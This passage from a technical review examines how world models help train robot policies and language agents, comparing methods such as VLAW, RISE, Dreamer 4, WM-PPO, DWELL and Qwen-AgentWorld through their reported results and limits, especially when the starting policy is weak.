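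Errors that grow during a test run suggest too little training data instead. Chen and colleagues tracked the model's error at each step and found what they call a "catastrophic cycle". The agent enters an unfamiliar state, the model gives the policy a distorted description of it, and the policy's next action leads to a still less familiar state. They also measured how unfamiliar the policy's inputs were, but this measure sometimes stayed low because the model had represented a new state as a familiar one. The model's error, measured against the real observation, is more reliable.

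The measurements can be faulty too. Three of Singh's four training runs seemed not to converge. One cause was a real fault in training. The code gave the model only one of every five actions, so the movement implied by the action was wrong by about twice the distance the agent typically moved. Another cause was a misleading validation loss, which a normalisation layer inflated by a factor of up to 300 while the training loss was flat or falling. Planning results from three of the runs were also invalid because Singh had tested the models on images from a debugging version of the environment that looked almost identical to the real one.

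## Robot systems that start from demonstrations or pretrained models

Most of the online agents described so far began with untrained networks and random actions. This is rarely practical on a real robot, because a person has to watch each attempt and then reset the scene. Robotics researchers therefore start by training the policy to copy human demonstrations, and they train the world model first on large robot datasets, ordinary video or a physics simulator.

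The policy is often a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers make one by further training an image-and-text model on robot recordings. The world model is usually a video generator that also takes the robot's commands as input. According to the survey, researchers first used such world models to check or rank candidate actions. Some now train the policy inside the world model and alternate between updating the two.

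A policy that starts from demonstrations does far better than random play but can still fail more often than it succeeds. Bateman and colleagues pointed out that demonstrations contain few failures, so a world model trained on them tends to predict success whatever the robot does.

### Models that show too much success

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this bias on 50 short clips of a real robot arm handling objects, of which 30 showed successes and 20 showed failures. They gave a pretrained world model the starting image and the recorded commands from each clip. After further training on demonstrations alone, the model predicted success for 11 of the 20 failures. After training on the policy's own attempts as well, it did so for only one, but it missed four of the 30 successes, up from two.

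The bias does more harm when the policy is weak. If a policy that succeeds 22% of the time generates 500 imagined attempts, about 110 would succeed in reality and 390 would fail. At the error rates above, the model trained on demonstrations would show success in about 103 of the 110 and 215 of the 390. A perfect judge that keeps the attempts that look successful would then keep about 318, of which 68% would fail in reality. The table gives this share for other policies.

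| Policy's real success rate | False share, model trained on demonstrations | False share, model also trained on the policy's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 14% | 2% |
| 46% | 41% | 6% |
| 22% | 68% | 17% |
| 14% | 78% | 26% |

The error rates come from only 50 clips, so these figures are rough. They also don't account for a policy trained to maximise imagined success, which would run into more of the model's mistakes.

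In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern when they ran checkpoints of a policy in a simulator and in two ordinary world models. Both world models overestimated success, especially for the weaker checkpoints, so the gap between good and bad checkpoints looked smaller than it was.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, trained six world models on expert demonstrations from a simulator. They then tested the models on other actions, such as slightly altered ones, ones from a learned policy and ones copied from a different starting position. They replayed every sequence in the simulator to get the correct result. All six models predicted the gripper's path less accurately for these actions than for demonstrated ones. The error, which combines position and rotation, was larger by the equivalent of 1.0 to 3.5 centimetres.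 Adding such actions to the training data reduced the average error of all six models.

### The VLAW loop

VLAW (February 2026) tries to remove the bias by collecting the missing failures. It starts with a VLA model called π0.5, which Guo and colleagues trained further on 25 demonstrations for each of five kinds of task: stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping marks off a whiteboard, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle. Its world model, Ctrl-World, had already learned from DROID, a dataset of about 95,000 recordings from the same type of robot. Each round then has five steps:

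1. Run the policy on the real robot 50 times per task, and label each attempt a success or a failure.
2. Train the world model further on all the attempts so far, failures included. Mix in the original DROID data so that the model does not overfit to the new attempts.
3. Let the policy act inside the world model, starting from real recorded images, to generate 500 imagined attempts per task.
4. Show each imagined video to a reward model, which judges whether the robot completed the task. Keep the video only if the reward model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8.
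5. Train the policy to imitate the successful attempts, both real and imagined.

The reward model is a general vision-language model that Guo and colleagues trained on the real labels in the first round. The threshold matters because the reward model is also too lenient. When it gave plain yes-or-no answers on 40 human-labelled videos, it classed 8 of the 18 failures as successes.

Failed attempts train the world model but never directly train the policy, which imitates only its own better attempts. The loop therefore has no examples of movements that the policy never tries. The world model supplies more attempts to learn from. On the circle-drawing task, the first policy succeeded 22% of the time, so 50 real attempts gave about 11 successes to imitate. At the same rate, 500 imagined attempts would give about 110. The policy can also retry in the model from a position where its real attempt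 failed.

Guo and colleagues ran two rounds and compared VLAW with a policy that made the same number of real attempts but imitated only the real successes. The table gives the average success rate over the five tasks, with 50 attempts per task.

| Stage | Real successes only | VLAW |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| After one round | 64.8% | 74.4% |
| After two rounds | 75.2% | 86.8% |

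About 29 of VLAW's 41 points of improvement needed no world model, and the imagined attempts added the other 12. (The paper's abstract gives the total gain as 39.2 points, but its detailed results give 40.8.) After two rounds, the imagined attempts had added the most on the tasks the first policy did worst. They added 22 points on drawing, where the first policy's success rate was 22%, 18 on scooping (44%), 10 on wiping (46%), and 4 each on stacking (62%) and opening the book (56%). The easier tasks had less room to improve, and a difference of 4 points is only two attempts in 50.

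In two ablations on the drawing task, halving the number of imagined attempts to 250 lowered the success rate, and leaving out the real successes lowered it further. The imagined attempts did not replace the real successes, even though the model had learned from failures.

Chen, Liu and colleagues also question such gains, because imagined videos may help a policy simply by showing it more varied images, even if the model predicts the effects of actions badly.

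### A reproduction that made the policy worse

In August 2026, Chen, Liu and colleagues reported running the VLAW procedure in a simulator with the same world model, Ctrl-World, but a different policy and a task that involves rotating a QR code. The policy's success rate over 100 episodes fell from 59% to 46% after the first round and 14% after the second, although each round trained both the policy and the world model on new data.

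Some of the imagined attempts appeared to make progress only because of visual errors, such as a distorted arm or a gripper that vanished. Others looked plausible but did not follow the commands. In a second task, the robot has to pick up a container and empty it into a bin. In one example, the policy's actions failed to lift the container in the simulator, but the world model showed the robot lifting it and pouring out the contents. A policy that imitates this video learns to repeat actions that don't work.

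False successes can also make each round worse than the last, because their share of the kept attempts grows as the policy weakens. At the error rates of VLAW's demonstration-trained model, they would make up 29% of the kept attempts for a policy that succeeds 59% of the time, 41% for one that succeeds 46% of the time and 78% for one that succeeds 14% of the time. The QR-code runs fit this explanation, but Chen, Liu and colleagues did not measure the share of false successes in them. Their test also differed from VLAW's in its task, policy and setting, so it shows that the procedure can fail elsewhere but does not refute the original results.

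They then added two screens between the imagined attempts and the policy. The first uses a reward model to score progress on the task and rejects videos that score 0.8 or less. The second checks whether the video follows the commands. A separate network estimates the gripper's rotation in each frame, and the screen compares this with the rotation that the commands should have produced. It combines the error with the distance between the points where the robot's gripper and the expert's gripper closed. A greater distance improves the combined score, so a video with a fairly large rotation error can still pass.

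The screens rejected most of the data, keeping between 323 and 553 of the 3,000 imagined attempts in each round of the bin task. Chen, Liu and colleagues used this procedure to compare Ctrl-World, trained on demonstrations, with their own model, WorldSync, which had learned from a much wider range of simulated actions. One of WorldSync's training losses penalises errors in the predicted difference between two recordings that start from the same image and continue with different actions. The table gives success rates from 100 trials of the simulated task and 25 of each real one.

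| Task | Rounds | Starting policy | With Ctrl-World | With WorldSync |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emptying a container (simulated) | 2 | 52% | 57% | 65% |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 48% | 56% | 68% |
| Packing a box | 1 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Moving bread from a toaster | 1 | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Putting pens in a holder | 1 | 72% | 64% | 88% |

With only 25 trials, a 12-point gap is three attempts, but WorldSync did better on all five tasks. On the pen task, training with Ctrl-World made the policy worse despite the screens, so filtering did not fully make up for a poor model. Chen, Liu and colleagues did not repeat the QR-code task with the screens or the bin task without them, so it is unclear how much the screens themselves helped.

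### Failures from play and from a simulator

VLAW gets its failures from the policy it is trying to improve. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) collects them through autonomous play. A vision-language model proposes a task based on the scene, such as pushing or stacking an object, and a VLA policy attempts it. The system deliberately varies the wording of the instructions, because small changes often make the policy behave differently. If an object drifts towards the edge of the arm's reach, the next instruction is to bring it back. The system can run unattended for up to eight hours, including overnight.

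Yin and colleagues trained the same video model on different data and tested it on several kinds of event. The scores measure how different the predicted video looks from the real one, so lower is better.

| Training data | Successes | Missed grasps | Slips | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Human play, 6 hours | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.080 |
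| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.076 |

A video model trained on six hours of robot play predicted successes about as well as one trained on six hours of demonstrations, and its error on missed grasps was 17.5% lower. Reinforcement learning inside the play-trained model raised real-world success rates by up to 65% over the pretrained policy. However, the VLA policy could already carry out ordinary commands, and the video model had already learned from DROID. The comparison therefore supports training on varied attempts by a fairly competent policy, but it doesn't test random movement.

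Simulators can produce failures much more cheaply. Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, in *Simulation Distillation*, use one to prepare nearly everything the robot needs:

1. Train an expert policy in the simulator, where the program can read the exact state of every object. Save the expert's critic and some weaker checkpoints.
2. Generate rollouts that switch between the expert and the weaker checkpoints, with bursts of random actions added.
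3. Use these rollouts to train a world model that can plan from raw observations. It consists of an encoder that compresses observations, a dynamics model, a reward model and a critic.
4. Plan with this world model on the real robot, and update only the dynamics model on the new data.

The encoder, reward model and critic stay frozen. The critic only has to rank situations correctly, for example by valuing a peg near its hole above a peg on the table. This ranking is much the same in the simulator and in reality. Friction and contact differ more, but the dynamics model can learn them from single recorded steps. The robot therefore doesn't have to learn long-term values from its own few attempts.

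The method improved with 15 to 30 minutes of real data on four tasks, two with an arm and two with a four-legged robot. It typically scored about twice as high as any other method tested. On a slippery slope, the pretrained model predicted that the robot's foot would stay in place where it actually slid. After the update, the model predicted the slide and the planner chose different steps.

Levy and colleagues also compared pretraining data in simulation. The robot inserted a peg in 90% of trials with the usual mixture of rollouts, but in only 10% with the same amount of expert data alone. On a task that involves screwing in a table leg, the rates were 85% and 5%. The planner considers many bad actions, and the model learns from the mixed data what those actions do. The mixture therefore helped even though a full expert was available, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the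 data from weaker checkpoints from that of the random actions.

Levy and colleagues freeze most of the world model, and they note that performance can stop improving when the frozen critic no longer distinguishes good attempts from better ones. But unfreezing the critic on the robot caused it to forget what it had learned, and unfreezing the encoder made performance collapse. The approach also needs a simulator reasonably close to the real task.

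### Training inside a model that stays fixed

Some systems collect all their real data first and then improve the policy in a frozen model. They run no real trials during this second stage to correct the error when the model overrates an action, so they need other ways to limit the effect of such errors.

*RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains the world model and the policy on the same recordings, which include expert demonstrations and the policy's successes and failures. The policy also learns from some human corrections. The world model starts as a video generator pretrained on large robot datasets. A separate network estimates how far along the task is in any image.

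From a recorded state, the policy proposes a short block of actions and the world model generates the resulting video. The score is the average progress in the imagined frames minus the progress at the start. If progress is 0.40 at the start and 0.42, 0.45 and 0.48 in three imagined frames, the score is 0.05. The policy then learns to produce the block when given that score, so it can learn from bad actions as well as good ones. On the real robot, it always receives the best possible score as input. Imagined rollouts run for at most two blocks, which limits compounding error, and every training batch includes recorded data.

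RISE succeeded in 85% of attempts at sorting bricks from a moving conveyor, 85% at packing a backpack and 95% at closing a box. RECAP, an earlier method, reached 50%, 40% and 60% on the same tasks. It uses the same recordings and also trains the policy on scored actions, but it has no imagined rollouts.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, apply the same idea to the video game Minecraft. Their agent, Dreamer 4, never plays the game during training. It learns in three phases:

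1. The world model learns to predict video from recorded play. Only a small part of the video needs to include the players' actions.
2. The agent learns to imitate the actions in the recordings and to predict rewards.
3. The policy practises inside the model by reinforcement learning, starting each imagined rollout from a recorded situation. The world model itself stays frozen.

Two features of the third phase limit model exploitation. A penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a frozen copy of the imitating policy. The update also uses only whether an imagined action did better or worse than expected, so a large imagined gain counts no more than a small one.

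Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft using only recorded data. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 did substantially better than OpenAI's earlier offline agent, VPT, using a hundredth of the data, and it also outperformed imitation of the recordings. Its policy had already learned to copy human players before it began training in the world model, so it did not start out weak.

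Liu and colleagues also freeze the world model before they train the policy, but they first correct its bias. They train the model on the policy's successes and failures, and penalise it when a whole imagined sequence differs from the recorded result of the same actions. Their starting policies had learned from one demonstration per task. In simulation, reinforcement learning inside this model raised one policy's average success rate from 53.3% to 90.0%, close to the result of training in the simulator itself. They warn that an improving policy may move into states the fixed model has not learned, and suggest alternating between model and policy updates as future work.

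### What comes from pretraining and what from the loop

A final success rate combines the effects of pretraining, extra real data and imagined practice, and researchers can separate them only by removing one at a time. VLAW's control, which uses only real successes, measures the effect of imagined practice. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on the brick-sorting task. Without imagined data, the policy succeeded in 35% of attempts. Adding imagined results for its own actions from recorded states raised this to 40%, and letting it also continue from imagined states raised it to 70%. Most of the benefit came from practice in situations that the recordings did not contain.

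When Yang and colleagues left out the world model's pretraining in the same test, the success rate fell to 15%, less than half the rate without any imagined practice. Imagined practice therefore helped when the world model was pretrained but did harm when it was not. Success rates are hard to compare across RISE experiments, however. The full method scored 85% on this task in the main comparison but 70% in this ablation. In another test, which varied the share of recorded data, success peaked at 50% when 60% of the data were recorded and fell to 5% when only 10% were.

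Chen, Liu and colleagues found a much smaller effect from pretraining on robot data. Pretraining WorldSync on about 1,011 hours of robot recordings lowered its combined error, which also penalises broken-looking videos, only from 0.0234 to 0.0228, and slightly raised the error in the gripper's path. With or without this step, WorldSync started from a general video model and then learned from a wide range of simulated actions. Pretraining probably matters less when the later data cover many different actions, which RISE's recordings of a few tasks may not have done.

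In Liu and colleagues' four real-robot tasks, reinforcement learning in the uncorrected world model raised the average success rate by 8 points, and correcting the model first added another 12. Both policies started from the same demonstrations, so the additional 12 points came from the better model.

Simulation Distillation gives the clearest evidence that updating the model on the robot's own data helps. In its basic version, only the dynamics model changes between rounds, so any improvement over the robot's first attempts comes from training that model on the new data. On the two arm tasks, successes per minute rose by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. But the robot chose its actions by planning with the model, so the experiment does not show whether a separately trained policy would also have improved.

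VLAW updates both the world model and the policy, and its policy improved in both rounds. Guo and colleagues showed that real attempts make the world model more accurate, but they did not report its accuracy for each round. They also did not train a second-round policy inside the first-round model, a comparison that would show whether the second model update contributed to the second-round gain.

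## Language agents that learn to predict their environments

A language agent is a large language model that acts on an environment such as a computer terminal, a website or a text game. It repeatedly writes a command and receives text in return. This text, called an observation, usually shows only part of the environment's state. For example, a terminal prints the result of a command but not the contents of every file on the machine. A world model for such an agent predicts the next observation from the history and the new command.

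Like the pretrained robot models, a language model contains some information about its environment before the agent acts in it. It learned to predict the next piece of text from data that included error messages, manuals and terminal logs, so it can make a reasonable guess at what a command will return.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, measures how good these guesses are. The test has 2,170 predictions in seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web search and Android phones. A separate language model compares each prediction with the real observation and scores it from 0 to 100. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters scored 47.7 before any training as a world model and 56.4 afterwards. The team's largest world model scored 58.7, just above the 58.3 of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general model. Web search was the hardest to predict because the right answer depends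 on web pages that keep changing, and no model scored above 37.8 on it.

### Observation prediction as an extra training objective

Wolfe explains in *Agentic World Models* that reinforcement learning for language agents normally trains only on the text the agent wrote, not on the environment's replies. So if the only reward is for finishing the task, a weak agent learns little from its failures. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, compares several attempts at the same task and favours those that did better than the group's average. If every attempt in a group fails, each scores the average and the policy doesn't change.

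*ECHO* (2026) adds the environment's replies to the training. The total loss is

L = L_GRPO + λL_Env,

where L_Env is the model's error in predicting the observations and λ sets its weight. The network already processes the whole rollout to compute the GRPO loss, so the extra loss needs no further rollouts. The observations come from the current policy's own attempts, so the prediction targets change as the policy reaches new situations. Eight failed attempts can now teach the model what its commands did.

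According to *Qwen-AgentWorld*, this roughly doubled performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. But Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got mixed results with a similar method, PaW, in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*. They used a language model with 4 billion parameters in two text environments. In ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, by choosing from a list of permitted actions. In ScienceWorld, it does elementary science experiments by writing its own commands. Choosing the wrong object as its answer there ends the task in failure. Both environments give a reward of 1 for finishing within 40 actions and 0 otherwise.

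Adding PaW's prediction loss raised success on ALFWorld from 63.5% to 85.4%. On ScienceWorld it lowered success from 39.3% to 35.6%, even with the best of three loss weights. With the published loss weight, the policy stopped writing its actions in the required format, and the share of responses without a readable action rose from 0.8% to 78% in four iterations. Each PaW result comes from a single run, but the format failure suggests that training one set of weights both to act and to predict is risky.

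### How WM-PPO scores predicted results

An agent cannot tell from a predicted observation alone whether the result is good. Opening a cabinet may return a long list of useless objects, while heating a mug may return only one short sentence but make success possible. WM-PPO, by Gao and colleagues, builds on PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a policy and a critic on recent attempts and limits how far each update changes the policy. WM-PPO uses the critic to judge the predicted results. With a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end and no discounting, the critic estimates the chance that the current policy will go on to succeed.

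Gao and colleagues started with a warm-up of 12 iterations of ordinary PPO. The resulting policy succeeded in 27.0% of ALFWorld games and 20.8% of ScienceWorld games. They trained the first world model on the transitions recorded during this warm-up, 29,030 for ALFWorld and 10,291 for ScienceWorld, so its data came from a weak policy. The policy, critic and world model are separate sets of added weights on the same frozen language model, so learning to predict does not overwrite the policy. Each later iteration has five steps:

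1. The policy attempts 64 tasks. At every step it proposes four actions and takes the first.
2. The world model predicts the next observation for each different proposal, and the critic scores the situation that would result. In ScienceWorld, a predicted success or failure counts directly as 1 or 0.
3. PPO updates the policy on the real attempts. An extra term in the same update shifts probability towards the proposal with the highest score. If one of the four proposals is the favourite, it gets an advantage of +¾ and the others get −¼ each, all multiplied by a weight.
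4. The critic learns mainly from real outcomes. The average score of the four proposals serves as an extra target, multiplied by the same weight.
5. The world model trains on the new real transitions.

Gao and colleagues call the extra policy term in step 3 the policy channel and the extra critic target in step 4 the value channel. A gate sets their shared weight. For each task, the agent goes back to a random step of its attempt three times, tries a different action there and plays on to the end. It can return to the same situation by replaying its earlier actions because the environments are deterministic. Each branch gives a pair of actions with known outcomes.

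The gate sorts the pairs into three groups by their margin, which is the difference between the two actions' scores. A pair counts as +1 if the action with the higher score succeeded and the other failed, −1 if the reverse happened, and 0 if the outcomes were the same. The gain g is the average over the n pairs that a group collected in the previous four iterations. The group's weight is

w = n/(n + 40) × g/0.05,

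limited to the range from 0 to 1. With fewer than 20 pairs, the weight is zero. Suppose a group has 160 pairs, and the higher-scored action did better in 12 of them and worse in 4. Then g is 0.05 and the weight is 0.8. With 9 better and 8 worse, the weight is only 0.1.

Inverse-variance weighting relies on several networks disagreeing where they are wrong, whereas the gate compares the scores with actual outcomes. If the critic and world model repeatedly score bad actions highly, the gate reduces their influence even if there is no sign of uncertainty. In the first iteration after the warm-up, the gate has no pairs of scores and outcomes, so its weights are zero and the agent trains without the model's guidance.

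### Choosing actions by their predicted results

Before training online, Gao and colleagues tested whether the scores could guide a fixed policy on ALFWorld. PPO had already trained this policy to 53.6% success, so it was no longer the weak policy from the warm-up. At each step the policy proposed four actions, and the experiment varied only how the agent chose among them.

| Rule for choosing among the proposals | Success |
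|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.9% |
| Critic's score, results predicted by the untrained language model | 61.7% |
| Critic's score, results predicted by the trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic's score, true results | 70.4% |

Using the true results scored 13.5 points higher than a vote. The untrained language model provided 4.8 of those points, and training it added 4.7. However, 44% of the 48,000 transitions in its training data came from actions that the policy proposed but did not choose, which Gao and colleagues tried out in copies of the game. An agent acting normally would not have that data, and WM-PPO's online model trains only on actions the agent took. The diagnostic therefore shows what a model can do when its training data covers the policy's options unusually well.

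The model's predictions were exactly right 99.7% of the time when the observation followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of the time when it revealed new objects. If the agent picks up a mug from a table, for example, the game's reply contains nothing new. The contents of a closed cabinet, however, differ between games and can't be inferred from the agent's history, so a model could learn the game's rules perfectly and still be unable to predict them.

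The model can learn which objects tend to be where. After training, it scored 0.81 at predicting whether the object the agent needed would turn up, compared with 0.62 before training and 0.5 for guessing. When Gao and colleagues deleted newly revealed objects from the true results, success fell from 70.4% to 59.1%, so much of the benefit of knowing the result comes from these objects, which are the hardest part to predict.

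The critic was unreliable too. Gao and colleagues took 195 pairs of actions and estimated each action's chance of success by taking it and playing on, three times. The critic ranked 57% of the pairs correctly, little better than guessing. It was right on 71% of the quarter of pairs with the largest margins, which is why the gate treats large and small margins separately.

Finally, they tested whether the policy could learn from the scores. One round of training on the preferred actions, with no task reward, raised the policy's own success rate from 57.1% to 65.3%. The same training with majority-vote labels resulted in 56.9%.

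### What the online experiments show about a weak policy's data

After online training on ALFWorld, WM-PPO succeeded in 87.5% of games and PPO in 63.5%. On ScienceWorld, WM-PPO reached 52.9% and PPO 39.3%. WM-PPO used 3% fewer real steps than PPO on ALFWorld and 13% more on ScienceWorld. The table compares WM-PPO with versions that lack some of its parts. Scores are averages over three runs, except for the version with a fixed world model, which was run once.

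| Method | ALFWorld, iteration 24 | ALFWorld, iteration 36 | ScienceWorld, iteration 24 | ScienceWorld, iteration 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 47.1% | 63.5% | 26.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO with branches, no world model | 54.0% | 78.5% | 27.1% | 40.8% |
| Policy channel, world model fixed after warm-up | 67.2% | 76.3% | 22.9% | 38.7% |
| Policy channel, world model updated | 68.4% | 88.4% | 26.6% | 47.2% |
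| Full WM-PPO | 55.7% | 87.5% | 28.5% | 52.9% |

On ALFWorld, WM-PPO is 24 points ahead of PPO at iteration 36. Adding only the branches, which show the agent two outcomes from the same situation, accounts for 15 of those points. On ScienceWorld the branches added only 1.5 points, so nearly all of the gain came from using the world model and critic.

The version with a fixed world model is the closest test of the report's central question, because its model learned only from the warm-up policy's data. On ALFWorld, the warm-up policy failed 73% of the time, yet after 12 more iterations the agent with the fixed model was 13 points ahead of the version with branches alone. By iteration 36, it was slightly behind. On ScienceWorld, the fixed model never helped.

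Gao and colleagues compared a fixed world model with an updated one on ScienceWorld. As the policy changed, the fixed model's share of exact predictions fell from 81% to 68%, while the updated model's stayed between 84% and 86%. The updated model also predicted about three quarters of the steps that ended an episode, while the fixed model predicted half. The weak policy's data were enough to start with, but the model needed new data to remain useful.

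The value channel added 5.7 points on ScienceWorld, but on ALFWorld the full method was almost 13 points behind the policy channel alone at iteration 24 and did no better at iteration 36. The value channel's extra target comes from the critic's own scores, so it may have reinforced the critic's early errors, although the experiments don't test this.

The gate ablation used one run per setting on ScienceWorld. With the gate, success reached 54.9%. Giving every comparison full weight led to faster progress at first, but success ended at only 44.0% because comparisons that were little better than guesses kept influencing the policy. Using only the comparisons with the largest margins gave 48.6%. The corresponding PPO run reached 40.5%.

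Late in ScienceWorld training, comparisons of two actions were most reliable when the model predicted that one of them would end the task. The preferred action then had the better outcome in 95% of the pairs whose outcomes differed, compared with 62% when both actions left the task running. Much of the model's help on ScienceWorld may therefore have come from predicting irreversible mistakes, such as choosing an answer too early.

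On ALFWorld, WM-PPO's main advantage over PPO was that it learned faster. By iteration 55, PPO had reached 85.0%, WM-PPO 88.7%, and the version with the fixed model 93.4% in its single run. WM-PPO also used 2.7 times as many GPU-hours per iteration as PPO on ALFWorld and 3.8 times as many on ScienceWorld, so it makes sense only when real steps are slow or expensive. The branches also need an environment that can return to an earlier situation, which a live website or a customer's database usually can't do.

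### A vision-language agent that learns from random play

Some agents receive images instead of text. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (Li, Bai et al., October 2026) introduced DWELL, which uses one pretrained vision-language model as both policy and world model, with separate added weights for each role. DWELL predicts a compressed description of the next situation rather than generating future images, and the policy chooses its next action directly from that description.

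DWELL relies on imagination more than WM-PPO does, because its policy learns entirely from imagined rewards. The imagined rollouts are only four steps long in most of the tasks, so the critic has to estimate everything that comes after. An untrained critic would push the policy in arbitrary directions. Li and colleagues therefore train the critic first, on recorded real experience, while the policy and the world model stay fixed. The target for each recorded state is

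Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁,

which adds up the real rewards until the episode ends. If the recorded segment stops earlier, the critic's estimate for its last state fills in the rest. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for solving a puzzle, the three states before the solution get targets of 1, 0.99 and 0.98. The critic can then tell a nearly solved puzzle from a hopeless one before the policy starts to follow it. This works only if the recorded play includes some successes.

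Li and colleagues did not test DWELL without the critic warm-up, so the warm-up's contribution is unknown. They gave the same warm-up to LeWorldModel, the other model-based agent in their comparison, so the warm-up can't explain DWELL's lead over that agent.

The source of the first data differs between tasks. For the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and for FrozenLake, in which the player crosses ice without falling into a hole, the first 5,000 episodes came from random play. (A settings table lists the collection as "mixed", but the detailed description gives it as random.) For Navigation, in which the agent finds its way through a simulated home, half of the episodes came from a goal-directed policy, and others from a noisy version of it and from random play. For EB-ALFRED, a set of long household tasks, two thirds came from a scripted policy. The results table gives average success rates over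 three runs. The starting model is the pretrained model before any of this training.

| Task | Starting model | PPO | GRPO | LeWorldModel | DWELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 13% | 29% | 21% | 44% | 53% |
| FrozenLake | 14% | 22% | 19% | 29% | 51% |
| Navigation | 23% | 28% | 73% | 29% | 39% |
| EB-ALFRED | 1% | 6% | 10% | 13% | 18% |

Only the two puzzles test learning from a weak policy's data, and DWELL did best on both. Random play suits them because the boards are small and a random player will make most kinds of move. In the earlier Sokoban experiment with a small language model, learning to predict from random moves instead of the model's own moves led to worse play. DWELL uses random moves only at the start, and the policy then collects new episodes. On Navigation, GRPO did much better than any method with a world model. Li and colleagues suggest that the current view often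 already shows which way to go, so predicting the next one adds little.

The EB-ALFRED result provides little evidence about weak policies. Besides the scripted data, the policy began by imitating successful demonstrations and collected no new real episodes during training.

Li and colleagues also froze the world model after its first training on the two puzzles. With the frozen model, the policy kept pace with the full version at first, then stopped improving while the full version continued. This matches the ALFWorld result between iterations 24 and 36. In the puzzles, DWELL also undoes a policy update if the policy's ability to rank actions on held-out real transitions falls below a threshold. Like WM-PPO's gate, this safeguard uses real data to check what the agent has learned from predictions.

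### A world model trained on other agents' experience

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026) avoids the circular dependence between policy and world model by collecting the data first. Its training draws on more than 10 million recorded interactions from agents that the Qwen team ran on automatically generated tasks, public logs of terminal sessions and tool use, and recordings from the development of other Qwen models. Most of these agents were presumably far more capable than a beginner, and the team did not test training on data from weak agents alone.

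A world model can also be built from a much smaller dataset of successful runs. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) builds a text simulator of ALFWorld by turning 40 successful attempts (836 steps) into a written collection of actions, rules and notes. WM-PPO's first model of the same game used about 35 times as many transitions, mostly from a policy that failed. The smaller dataset requires someone who can succeed 40 times, while WM-PPO can start with a beginner that acts for long enough.

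The Qwen team used its world model in two ways, one of which was to replace the real environment. The team wrote 4,000 simulated office and coding environments based on a few real recordings, and trained a 35-billion-parameter agent in them. The agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval, a test of everyday digital work, and from 47.9 to 55.0 on the similar QwenClawBench. When a general Qwen model without world-model training served as the simulator, the agent scored 66.7 and 47.8. The agent therefore benefited from the simulator's world-model training, and a rough pretrained world model was not enough.

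But simulation helped with tool use only when the simulator received extra information. Without it, the agent's success on Tool Decathlon, a test that spans 32 applications, fell from 32.4% to 31.5%. The team then gave the simulator a summary of the hidden state, such as what the databases contained and which permissions applied, along with instructions to introduce specific errors. Success rose to 36.1%, and on a second test, MCPMark, it rose from 21.5% to 33.8%. Because the team made both changes at once, it's unclear how much of the gain came from knowing the hidden state and how much from harder practice. However, a simulator can't learn what a database contains just by getting better at prediction, as with the closed cabinet in ALFWorld.

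These descriptions came from tasks that strong agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, had solved in real environments, with only verified successes kept. The simulated practice therefore depended on stronger agents for both the world model's data and the situations that model simulated.

For web search, the team avoided the hidden-state problem by building 1,000 fictional settings, each with its own database of made-up facts. They told the simulator to return only partial answers so that the agent had to keep looking. Over 60 training steps, the agent's score for filling in tables of facts from the real web rose from 34.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.6 when it trained with a live search engine. The agent was learning how to search rather than what the answers were, so the simulator didn't need to predict the real web.

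The team also used world-model training as a warm-up for the agent itself. They trained the same 35-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning to predict observations, rewarding predictions close to the real observations. The model used no tools during this training. The team then tested it on ordinary agent tasks without further training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
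| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| BFCL v4 (calling tools correctly) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The last two tests use kinds of tasks that the prediction training did not include. On Terminal-Bench, the share of correct predictions in the agent's own reasoning rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one example, the trained agent worked out that a mail server would reject an address before checking the setting the agent was about to change, so it changed a different setting. The untrained agent kept adjusting the wrong setting until it ran out of time.

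The comparison has no control that gave the model the same amount of reinforcement learning on another reasoning task, so part of the gain may come from extra reasoning practice and not from predicting environments. The agent could also already fix almost two thirds of the software bugs before the warm-up. The result is good evidence that learning to predict from data collected by capable agents can improve a capable agent. For a policy that starts out failing most of the time and has only its own records, the evidence comes from WM-PPO's first world model and DWELL's two puzzles.
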